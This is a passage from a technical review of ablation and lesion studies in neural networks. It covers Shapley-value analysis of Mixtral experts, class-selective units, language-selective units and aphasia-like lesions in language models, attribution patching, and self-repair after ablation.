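| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | Slight increase |
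| The lowest-ranked five | Fell by 4% |
| The lowest-ranked 70 | Fell by 14% |
| The highest-ranked one | Fell about as much as with the lowest-ranked 70 |
| The highest-ranked 40 | Fell to zero |

The ranking carries over from simple sums to word problems, which is good evidence that it picks out important experts. This doesn't show that lesions in combination are needed to find them, because Dixit and colleagues compared the top of the ranking with the bottom, but not with a ranking by single lesions or by how often the router selects each expert. The most important expert also stood out when they removed it alone, so a ranking that takes much less computation might have done nearly as well.

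Their third network generated pictures of faces. It had 1,987 filters, each of which processes an image or an intermediate version of it. The score was the brightness of every pixel in 32 generated faces, so each filter had a Shapley value for every pixel. Early filters affected large features of the face, while later ones affected edges, textures and colours. They grouped filters with similar effects and removed whole groups. Removing one group turned brown hair blond, and removing another replaced a smile that showed teeth with a closed-lip smile. When they removed the groups for eyes and teeth together, the mouth closed but a dark shape appeared around the eyes.

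### What an average cannot predict

A Shapley value averages the effects of adding an element to many combinations of other elements, and the effect in any one combination can be quite different from the average. Knowing that a group of filters contributes to the teeth is therefore not enough to predict that the face will close its mouth without them. The 19 units of the Space Invaders network can be damaged in 524,288 combinations, and 19 numbers cannot describe the results of all of them unless the units' effects add up.

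Two systems can even have identical Shapley values but respond differently to every lesion of a single element. The first of these is the two-element case, and in the second, a always adds 50 points and b always subtracts 50:

| Elements present | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 100 | 100 |
| a only | 100 | 150 |
| b only | 0 | 50 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 |

In both systems, the Shapley values are +50 for a and −50 for b. Removing a lowers performance by 100 points in the first system and by 50 in the second. Removing b has no effect in the first system and raises performance by 50 points in the second.

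An element can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect performance. Suppose a system has two elements, and its performance is 100 when both are present or both are missing, and 0 when only one is present. Each element raises performance by 100 if it is added second and lowers it by 100 if it is added first. These effects average to zero, so both Shapley values are zero. Yet removing either element from the intact system reduces performance from 100 to 0.

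The weight that the average gives to each amount of damage explains why it can differ so much from a single lesion. In a random order, an element is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so

γᵢ = (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁) / n

where gₖ is the average gain when the element joins k others. The last term, gₙ₋₁, is the loss from removing the element alone. It makes up one half of the average with two elements, but only 1/19 with the units of the Space Invaders network and 1/256 with Mixtral's experts. A unit can therefore have the highest value in a network that works perfectly well without it, as unit 0 apparently did.

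Half of an expert's Shapley value comes from versions of Mixtral in which about half or more of the other experts are missing. These versions probably cannot do most of the tasks, since losing the wrong 40 experts reduced Mixtral's accuracy on word problems to zero. They matter for dividing credit fairly, but much less for finding out what will happen if an intact model loses three particular experts. For that purpose, it would be better to remove those three and test the model, or to fit a predictor to the results of similar lesions. Performance functions like the one in Functional Contribution Analysis are designed for such predictions, as are the learned predictors for deep networks.

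A Shapley value also doesn't show what an element computes, as both Fakhar and Hilgetag and Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. The experimenters used the self-loop's high value to decide where to look, but they discovered that it suppressed "no action" only by examining the network's activity. The same problem would arise with the microprocessor. Suppose a game starts only if all of a certain K transistors are working, and no others matter. If the transistors are restored in random order, the game begins to work when the last of the K is restored, and each of the K is equally likely to be last. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 1/K of the total, whether it adds numbers, stores them or keeps time.

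## Removing parts of deep networks

Dixit and colleagues tested thousands of combinations of lesions to Mixtral's experts, but few experimenters do this with deep networks. Most choose a small set of units that look specialised in the intact network, remove them, and see whether the deficit is specialised too.

### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

In 2018 two groups removed units from image classifiers and came to apparently opposite conclusions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than other units. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

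selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit with means of 0.9 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8. The value is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit that only one class activates.

Morcos and colleagues studied networks trained on handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers,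 and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than unselective ones. They suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying them could be misleading.

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" (Morcos et al., 2018) describes experiments that removed units cumulatively in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that did best on new images stayed accurate through more removals than the five that did worst. These results suggest that networks that generalise well depend less on single units.

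Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy separately for each class. One of their networks classified photographs of places into 365 classes, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing this unit reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%.

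Zhou and colleagues confirmed that more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But selectivity was a good predictor of the largest loss on any single class. Both findings can be true because overall accuracy is an average over classes. A loss of 50 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.14 points. These invented units belong to a network with 100 classes:

| Unit removed | Loss on the worst class | Loss on each other class | Overall loss |
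|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unselective | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The selective unit is far more important to one class but less important overall. Averaging over classes is a weaker explanation when there are only ten, because a loss of 40 points on one class would still lower overall accuracy by 4 points. It therefore cannot fully explain the results for the digit and CIFAR-10 networks. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since a network can lose a selective unit without harm if other units respond to the same class.

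The largest of 365 losses will be fairly big by chance alone, so Zhou and colleagues needed a comparison. They randomly rotated a layer's activation space and removed one rotated direction at a time. Removing a single unit caused a larger loss on its worst class than removing one of these random directions did. In another test, they removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. This comparison is less convincing because they chose the units by the same measure they reported.

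The importance of single units also depended on training. Dropout, which silences random units during training, greatly reduced the losses for the worst-affected class in the layer where Zhou and colleagues applied it. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units in a single network mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, noted that removing units from a trained network can show whether it uses selective units, but not whether it had to develop them. They therefore added a term to the training objective that controlled how selective the units became. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concluded from their results that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can sometimes impair them. *On the special role of class-selective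 neurons in early training* (2023) added that selectivity seems to matter in the first passes through the training data. These findings do not contradict Zhou and colleagues, because a network may depend on its bed unit even if it could have learned to recognise bedrooms equally well without one.

### Removing clusters of units

Removing a whole group of similar units reduces the problem of redundancy. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) chose such groups without reference to any class. Melander and colleagues later chose them by their contributions to a class.

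In one study, researchers treated a network as a graph with units as nodes. The strength of the link between two units was the absolute value of the weight between them in one version, and the squared correlation between their activations in another. The researchers used a standard clustering algorithm to find groups with strong internal links, and divided each group by layer. They then removed each of these single-layer groups and compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

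Each cluster has a rank among these 20 groups, which they converted to a percentile p, with low values for the most damaging lesions. They summarised a network's n clusters by the Fisher statistic

F = −(1/n)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If the clusters were no different from random groups, F would average 0.98. They also calculated an average effect from 2x / (x + μ), where x is the loss from removing a cluster and μ is the mean loss from its random groups. An effect of 1.2 corresponds to a loss 1.5 times as large as the random mean. The results for clusters based on weights across the whole network were:

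| Network | Fisher statistic | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

In the second and fourth networks, unusually many clusters were important even though the average cluster was less important than a random group. This can happen because the statistic gives most weight to the lowest percentiles. If half of the clusters did more damage than all their random groups and half did less damage than all of them, F would be 1.86. So the method finds some important groups, but any given cluster it produces may not be important.

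The clusters were not specialised for particular classes. In every network, the average difference between the most and least affected class was smaller after removing a cluster than after removing a random group. Hod and colleagues also generated images to activate whole clusters, and one image could usually activate a cluster more strongly than a random group. This suggests that the clusters detect features that many classes share. The evidence is weaker for clusters based on correlated activations, because units that tend to be active together should be easy to activate together. For clusters based on weights, the advantage over random groups was smaller and sometimes absent.

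### What replaces a removed activation

Later layers always receive some value in place of a removed activation. If a unit's activation is h, its replacement is r and its weight to a later unit is w, the later unit's sum changes by w(r − h). Over many inputs, the average squared change is

w² × [variance of h + (mean of h − r)²]

The first term comes from losing the information in the unit's variation, and the second comes from shifting its average level. Replacing the activation with its mean removes the second term, which accounts for most of the effect of deleting a nearly constant unit, such as unit 1 in the four-unit example.

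This suggests that zero should be the more harmful choice, but Morcos and colleagues found the opposite when they removed growing numbers of units from CIFAR-10 networks. A likely reason is that their units had an activation of exactly zero whenever their input was negative. Suppose that a unit is at 0 for 90% of inputs and at 10 for the rest, that its weight is 1, and that the network's answer changes if the next sum shifts by more than 0.8:

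| Replacement | Shift when h is 0 | Shift when h is 10 | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 10% |
| Mean (1) | +1 | −9 | 100% |
| Value from a random input | 0 or +10 | 0 or −10 | 18% |
| Best constant (here 0) | 0 | −10 | 10% |

Replacing the unit's value with its mean, 1, gives the smallest average squared change, 9 compared with 10 for replacing it with zero. But it changes every answer, because the unit's value is never 1.

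Replacing a unit's activation with its value on another input always keeps the activation within the unit's normal range. Experimenters can choose the other input at random or match it to the original. If two sentences differ only in a person's name, swapping a unit's activation between them tests whether the unit carries information about the name, while leaving most of what the sentences share in place. A small effect then shows only that the unit does little to distinguish those two sentences, and the unit may still be important. The swapped value may also conflict with activations that still come from the original sentence.

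Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed choosing the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the activation is fixed at a

Neither zero nor the mean can give a lower average loss than the best constant, because both are constants themselves. Nor can values from random inputs, because their average loss is a weighted average of the losses from many constants and so cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. The loss that remains with the best constant shows how much worse the network performs without the component's information. Li and Janson report that the method finds smaller circuits (subsets of components that can do a task while the rest are ablated) with lower loss than earlier methods do.

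The best constant depends on the task and has to be optimised for each component. If several components are removed together, their best constants may differ from those for each one alone. The method is also unsuitable for studying the deletion of units to save computation or the death of brain cells, because both require knowing what happens when a unit's output is set to zero.

### Language-selective units

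Neuroscientists locate the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to 18 language models. These models are transformers, which process text through a stack of blocks. Each block updates a list of numbers for every token, and AlKhamissi and colleagues treated each number in the list after each block as a unit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per list, so it has 131,072 units.

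They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and calculated for every unit

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where m₁ and m₂ are its mean activations for sentences and non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The units with the highest values of t formed the model's "language network". This criterion selects units that reliably distinguish sentences from non-words, whether or not the model uses the distinction.

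To test the importance of the top-ranked units, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed between 0.125% and 1% of all units in each of ten models. For comparison, they separately removed three random sets of the same size from the rest of each model. They measured performance on two benchmarks of grammar and one of broader language understanding. Removing the top 0.125% lowered performance by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. After losing the top 1%, five models continued "The quick brown fox" with nonsense. After random lesions, four of the five still wrote that it jumps over the lazy dog, and the fifth changed the dog to a lamb.

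They then looked for units for other abilities in ten models trained to follow instructions. They compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for understanding other people's minds. Only three models showed evidence of specialised units for reasoning, and only four for understanding minds. In the others, removing the selected units did not specifically impair the ability in question, as had been expected.

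People with damage to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and understand what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models show no such separation, because a model that can't process sentences can't do any task presented in words. The lesions therefore show that language tasks need these units, but leave open whether other abilities need them too. The units' position in the network makes this problem worse, because each block in a transformer adds to the same list of numbers, and removing a number after one block also removes what earlier blocks added to it.

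*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a narrower test on Llama-3, using neurons chosen for their relation to a part of speech. Ablating these neurons changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases for verbs and 59.2% for adjectives, compared with 4.5% and 4.1% for random neurons. To establish specialisation for verbs, an experimenter would also need to show that ablating the verb neurons leaves adjectives mostly unchanged.

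### Language models damaged to imitate aphasia

Modellers are again trying to reproduce patients' errors, as Hinton and Shallice did, but now with networks that were not designed for that purpose. They mostly study two types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out grammatical words but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reported that removing experts from a mixture-of-experts model could reproduce both profiles.

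Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, with OLMo, a model without separate experts. They further trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with one type of aphasia, using 313 samples for Broca's and 63 for Wernicke's. During this training, they added up the absolute value of each weight times its gradient for every component. They treated the components with the highest totals as linked to that type of aphasia. They then damaged up to 2% of the components in the original model, either setting their outputs to zero or replacing their weights with random ones.

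The damaged models were tested on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that work as text. This clinical test combines scores for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one score out of 100, where anything below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored about 94 to 95. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, lesions aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered it faster than those aimed at Broca's. In OLMo, the two kinds of lesion led to similar scores as the damage grew.

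These results show that the ranking finds important components, but they are weak evidence for two distinct disorders. A single total cannot show whether one lesion mainly impairs grammar and the other meaning. The examples of damaged speech are suggestive but few. In one, the Broca lesion reduced OLMoE's answer to "How are you today?" to "Yes". Wang and colleagues used a classifier to check that the output resembled the right type of aphasia, but they applied it to the models trained on patients' speech, not to the lesioned ones. Components with large weights and gradients may also be important for producing any text. Repeating the ranking with transcripts of healthy speakers would show how many of the same components rank highest.

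In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested the resemblance more strictly. They damaged five models of about a billion parameters by setting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix to zero. In each layer they targeted seven matrices, four in the attention part, which passes information between tokens, and three in the feedforward part, which processes each token separately. This produced 2,528 lesions and 112,426 answers. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answers for 21 symptoms from a text-based aphasia test. It also scored 6,000 texts by people, 1,000 from speakers with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers.

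| Symptom | Human texts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The absolute rates depend on how many lesions were mild, but the mixture of symptoms also differed greatly between people and models. Symptoms that tend to occur together in people mostly did not in the models. In a subset scored by speech therapists, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classic type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 model texts. Roll and colleagues did find some lesions that resembled one type of aphasia more than another, but only when they searched for them. They concluded that aphasia depends on how a system learns and processes language, and does not inevitably result from damaging any language system.

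Feedforward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms. The difference was small, 3.7 percentage points across the whole profile, but it recurred in all three model families. Symptoms affecting grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, and damage beyond about 70% of the way through a model had almost no effect. Damaging one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters produced no detectable symptoms, so the results for small models may not apply to similar lesions in large ones.

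Roll and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, which makes repetition loops more likely. When they suppressed repetition, the contrast between attention and feedforward damage remained, but the comparison with people's combinations of symptoms changed. Replacing weights with their mean instead of zero made little difference.

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to match the naming patterns of individual patients. They used LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts pictures, and data from 278 people with aphasia who had been asked to name 175 pictures. The test sorts answers into seven categories: correct answers, failures to answer, invented words, unrelated words, and words related to the right one in meaning, in sound or in both. The intact model named 158 of the pictures correctly,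 so they used only those and scaled the results up to 175.

They damaged one of the model's 40 layers at a time by multiplying weights by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with a mean of 0. Ten levels of noise and ten proportions of units gave 4,000 forms of damage, each repeated with 50 sets of random numbers. The damage was severe, as the noise had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.0, which reverses the sign of 18% to 31% of the affected weights.

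The researchers found a form of damage that matched all seven categories for 79.5% of the patients, within limits based on how much people's scores vary between two tests. They found one that matched at least six categories for 97.8%. The model made too few errors based only on sound, which are common in some patients. Simulated comparisons indicated that the matches reflected the combination of categories, not just each category separately.

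A search through 4,000 forms of damage can produce a good match even if the mechanism is wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest using the model as a "digital twin". A better test of that use would be to fit the damage to a patient's errors on half of the pictures and predict the errors on the other half. Their control also counts against a specific mechanism, because the choice of units within a layer apparently mattered little. When they damaged only the units that responded most strongly during naming, the proportion of good matches changed by about one percentage point.

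### Controls for lesion experiments

The studies differ mainly in what they compared their lesions with:

| Study | Comparison | What they measured | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Random units and random directions | Accuracy on each class | Two designs, two sets of images |
| Hod and colleagues | 19 random groups from the same layer | Overall and class accuracy | Six designs, some trained five times |
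| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Three random sets from any layer | Three language benchmarks | Ten models |
| Wang and colleagues | Random components | One combined score | Two models |
| Roll and colleagues | Other matrices in the same layer | 21 symptoms | Five models |
| Yang and colleagues | Selected units and the whole layer | Seven types of answer | One model |

Random units should match the selected ones in layer as well as number. Since damage to late layers had little effect in Roll and colleagues' models, removing a random set with many late units could have little effect for that reason alone. Activation size can matter too. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compared selected units with random ones and with those least active during the task, in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

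The strength of a single comparison depends on the number of random sets. If the selected units are no different from random ones, removing them has a 1 in 4 chance of doing more damage than removing any of three random sets, and a 1 in 20 chance if there are 19 sets. Three sets per model can still be convincing if the selected units do the most damage in each of ten models, since the chance of that is about one in a million if the models are independent.

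Even a perfectly matched random lesion does not separate a selective deficit from general collapse. These invented scores show why:

| Lesion | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| 1% of units, selected for language | 55% | 28% |
| 1% of units, random | 89% | 59% |
| 8% of units, random | 55% | 28% |

The selected units are much more important than random ones, but a larger random lesion has exactly the same effects. These scores therefore give no evidence that the selected units are specialised for language. Showing specialisation would require the selected lesion to impair grammar more than a random lesion that does equal harm to arithmetic. A second lesion with the opposite effect would be stronger evidence, subject to the usual doubts about double dissociations. Roll and colleagues made a similar comparison between attention and feedforward lesions that caused similar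 numbers of symptoms, and the two profiles still differed.

Testing a damaged model on several tasks is of little use if it fails them all because it can't read the questions. An experimenter can check for this by testing whether the model still writes fluent text on an unrelated subject. This check is more important when scoring is automatic. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to undo aphasia-like lesions by changing the damaged model's activations. In 53 cases, the model's answer no longer counted as the intended type of aphasia, but the classifier used for scoring labelled 52 of these answers as scrambled text and none as healthy speech. Without a category for scrambled text, the classifier might have made the attempts look like successful treatment.

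A result also needs to hold across training runs. Zhou and colleagues trained one of their networks five times. They used units from three of the resulting networks to learn how a unit's responses relate to the class whose accuracy falls most when the unit is removed. For units in the other two, this relationship predicted the right class out of 365 in about 38% of cases. Large language models are too expensive to train repeatedly for this purpose, so experimenters usually test several existing models instead. These differ in design and training data as well as starting weights, so agreement between them is stronger evidence, but disagreement is harder to explain. AlKhamissi and colleagues, for example, found specialised units for reasoning and for understanding minds in only three or four models out of ten. The cause could be any of these differences or a poor method of selecting the units.

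## Predicting damage in deep networks

All these experimenters had to damage a network to find out what the damage would do. Large models have too many parts to test individually, so it would be useful to predict the effect from measurements on the intact model. In a network with one hidden layer, the contribution ratio gives the exact change in an output sum. But in a deep network, removing a part also changes the contributions of the later layers that receive input from it.

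### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of removing a component. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep their original values. The total effect is the change in the output when later components can change in response. The two effects are equal in a network with one hidden layer.

Suppose that an output sum receives a constant 1, an amount a from component A, and a further amount from a later component B, which takes A's output as its input. In the intact network a is 2, and removing A makes it 0. The total effect depends on how B responds:

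| B's role | B's contribution | Sum before | Sum after | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0.5a | 4 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Erasure | −0.7a | 1.6 | 1 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Backup | 1.4 − 0.7a | 3 | 2.4 | −2 | −0.6 |

The direct effect is −2 in all three cases, but it understates the damage in the first and overstates it in the erasure and backup cases. Self-repair, the total effect minus the direct effect, is 1.4 in both of those cases. In the erasure case, B counteracts A until A is removed, whereas in the backup case B contributes only after A is removed.

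### Estimating the change in loss

A network's loss L depends on the activation h of any component. If an experimenter replaces h with r, a Taylor series gives the approximate change in loss:

L(r) − L(h) ≈ (r − h)L′ + ½(r − h)²L″

L′ and L″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss at the intact value h. Removing a component sets r to 0, so the estimate is −hL′ + ½h²L″. The derivatives account for every route through later layers, so the formula estimates the total effect. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives L′ for every component.

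The four-unit example shows how the estimate depends on the size of the lesion. If the target is 1 and the loss is −ln y, removing a total contribution c from the output sum changes the loss by about c(1 − y) + ½c²y(1 − y):

| Units removed | Actual change in loss | First term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 2 | −0.019 | −0.023 | −0.019 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.108 |
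| 1 | 0.585 | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.328 | 0.224 | 0.635 |

Both versions work well for the small contributions of units 2 and 4. For units 1 and 3 together, the first term predicts only a sixth of the damage, because the loss rises much more steeply once the output leaves the flat part of the sigmoid.

Mozer and Smolensky used the first term in *Skeletonization* (1989), a method for removing unnecessary units. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error E without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid testing every unit, they imagined multiplying the unit's activation h by a gate α, which is 1 in the intact network and 0 after removal. They estimated relevance as −∂E/∂α at α = 1, which equals −h ∂E/∂h. This estimate assumes that the error changes at a constant rate as α falls from 1 to 0.

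Successful training makes this estimate less informative. Multiplying a unit's activation by α has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by α, so

∂E/∂α = w₁ ∂E/∂w₁ + w₂ ∂E/∂w₂ + … + wₙ ∂E/∂wₙ

At a minimum of the training error, every ∂E/∂w is zero, so the estimate averaged over the training patterns is zero for every unit, however important. Mozer and Smolensky reduced this problem by computing relevance from the absolute error |t − y| instead of the squared error they used for training.

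LeCun, Denker and Solla used the second term in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). They wanted to delete individual weights, and wrote the change in error as

ΔE ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (for i ≠ j)

where δᵢ is the change in weight i, gᵢ is the first derivative and Hᵢⱼ are the second derivatives. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, so that the first sum is zero. They also ignored the last sum, which describes how pairs of weights interact, and all higher terms. Deleting weight k means that δₖ = −wₖ, which leaves its saliency:

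sₖ = ½Hₖₖwₖ²

A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 400 has a saliency of 2, while a weight of 2 with a second derivative of 0.5 has a saliency of 1. The smaller weight is therefore more important, but ranking by size would place it second.

Large lesions break all three assumptions. Deleting 100 weights involves 100 individual terms and 4,950 pairwise terms, and the network is no longer at a minimum after the first deletion. In the four-unit example, deleting units 1 and 3 causes an actual change of 1.328. Adding their separate two-term estimates gives 0.46, and including their interaction raises the estimate to 0.635. LeCun and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest saliencies and retrained the network before deleting more. For this, the estimate has to identify harmless deletions, which are also the ones it predicts most accurately.

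### Attribution patching

In activation patching, an experimenter runs a model on one prompt but replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt. Testing each component requires a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP\** that the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so testing them all is impractical.

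Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching with the first term of the Taylor series, (r − h)L′, where r is the activation on the other prompt. It estimates the effect of every component with only two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimate for each pair of prompts before averaging, so positive and negative effects on different prompts do not cancel.

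They found two ways the method can miss important components. The first involves attention, which assigns each earlier token a share of the total weight. With two tokens, the first one's share is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. If a patch changes this difference from 6 to −2, the share falls from 0.998 to 0.119. But the method multiplies the slope at 6, which is 0.0025, by the change of 8, so it estimates a fall of 0.02, less than a fortieth of the actual one.

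The second arises when direct and indirect effects almost cancel. Suppose a patch has a direct effect of −2.0 and an indirect effect of +1.8, for a total of −0.2. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too high, the estimated total is −0.02, and the component seems a tenth as important as it is.

A corrected version, AtP*, recalculates the attention shares exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. To reduce cancellation, it also runs one backward pass per layer, each with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute estimates. Integrated Gradients, which Melander and colleagues used for contributions, is another way to handle flat regions.

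Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each method, they counted the runs needed to find the components with the largest actual effects and confirm them by patching. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than every alternative that did not use gradients, and AtP* missed fewer important components. Both were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated. The evidence for the cancellation explanation is mixed. Of the three neurons that the second correction helped most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected, but the third had no direct effect.

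These tests mainly compare rankings, so they support using the estimates to find important components, but not to predict how much damage each lesion will do.

### Self-repair after removing layers and heads

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or feedforward layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts. They then measured the change in the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

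"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that total effects were smaller than direct effects in most layers. The researchers had expected total effects to be at least as large, because damage to one layer should disrupt later ones. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the score of the favoured token, also lowered it less after the damage. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

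This compensation was partly predictable. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. If the slope of such a fit were 0.7, a layer with a direct effect of −2 would have a total effect of about −0.6. Correcting the direct effect in this way would not work for early layers. Removing them had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because they mainly prepare input for later layers.

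McGrath and colleagues found that a model trained without dropout could still compensate for missing parts. They therefore ruled out dropout, an earlier explanation, as a general cause of this ability.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed smaller components, individual attention heads, and used ordinary text. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which transfer information between tokens in different ways. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens from the models' training data in most experiments. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest.

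Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. For some heads, the direct effect did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit. A correction fitted to the average would therefore poorly predict the effect of removing a head on a particular prompt.

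Rushing and Nanda found that some of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the sum of all contributions by a scale factor S. If removing a head changes the factor to S′, and later components do not respond, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling has made up for more than half of the loss.

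In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with a value from other text, and for all tokens when they replaced it with zero. Across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to limit each percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging.

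Another part of the repair came from feedforward neurons that normally counteract the head. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last feedforward layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

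### Whether the compensation exists before the damage

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes that conclusion, arguing that what looks like repair is mostly opposition that was already present, as in the erasure case. A single deletion cannot test this because it does not distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

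They therefore varied the size of the intervention. Four language models had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues shifted the activation of these neurons in steps. At λ = 1 it had its normal value, at λ = −1 it had its value for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it was halfway between. They then measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the answer, and fitted

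E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the shifted neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection to them. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ±0.5 with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

In the example with components A and B, erasure and backup both have a slope of −0.7 and differ only in a constant. On this account, a backup may contribute nothing in the intact network because a constant happens to balance its opposition, so it need not switch on when another component is damaged.

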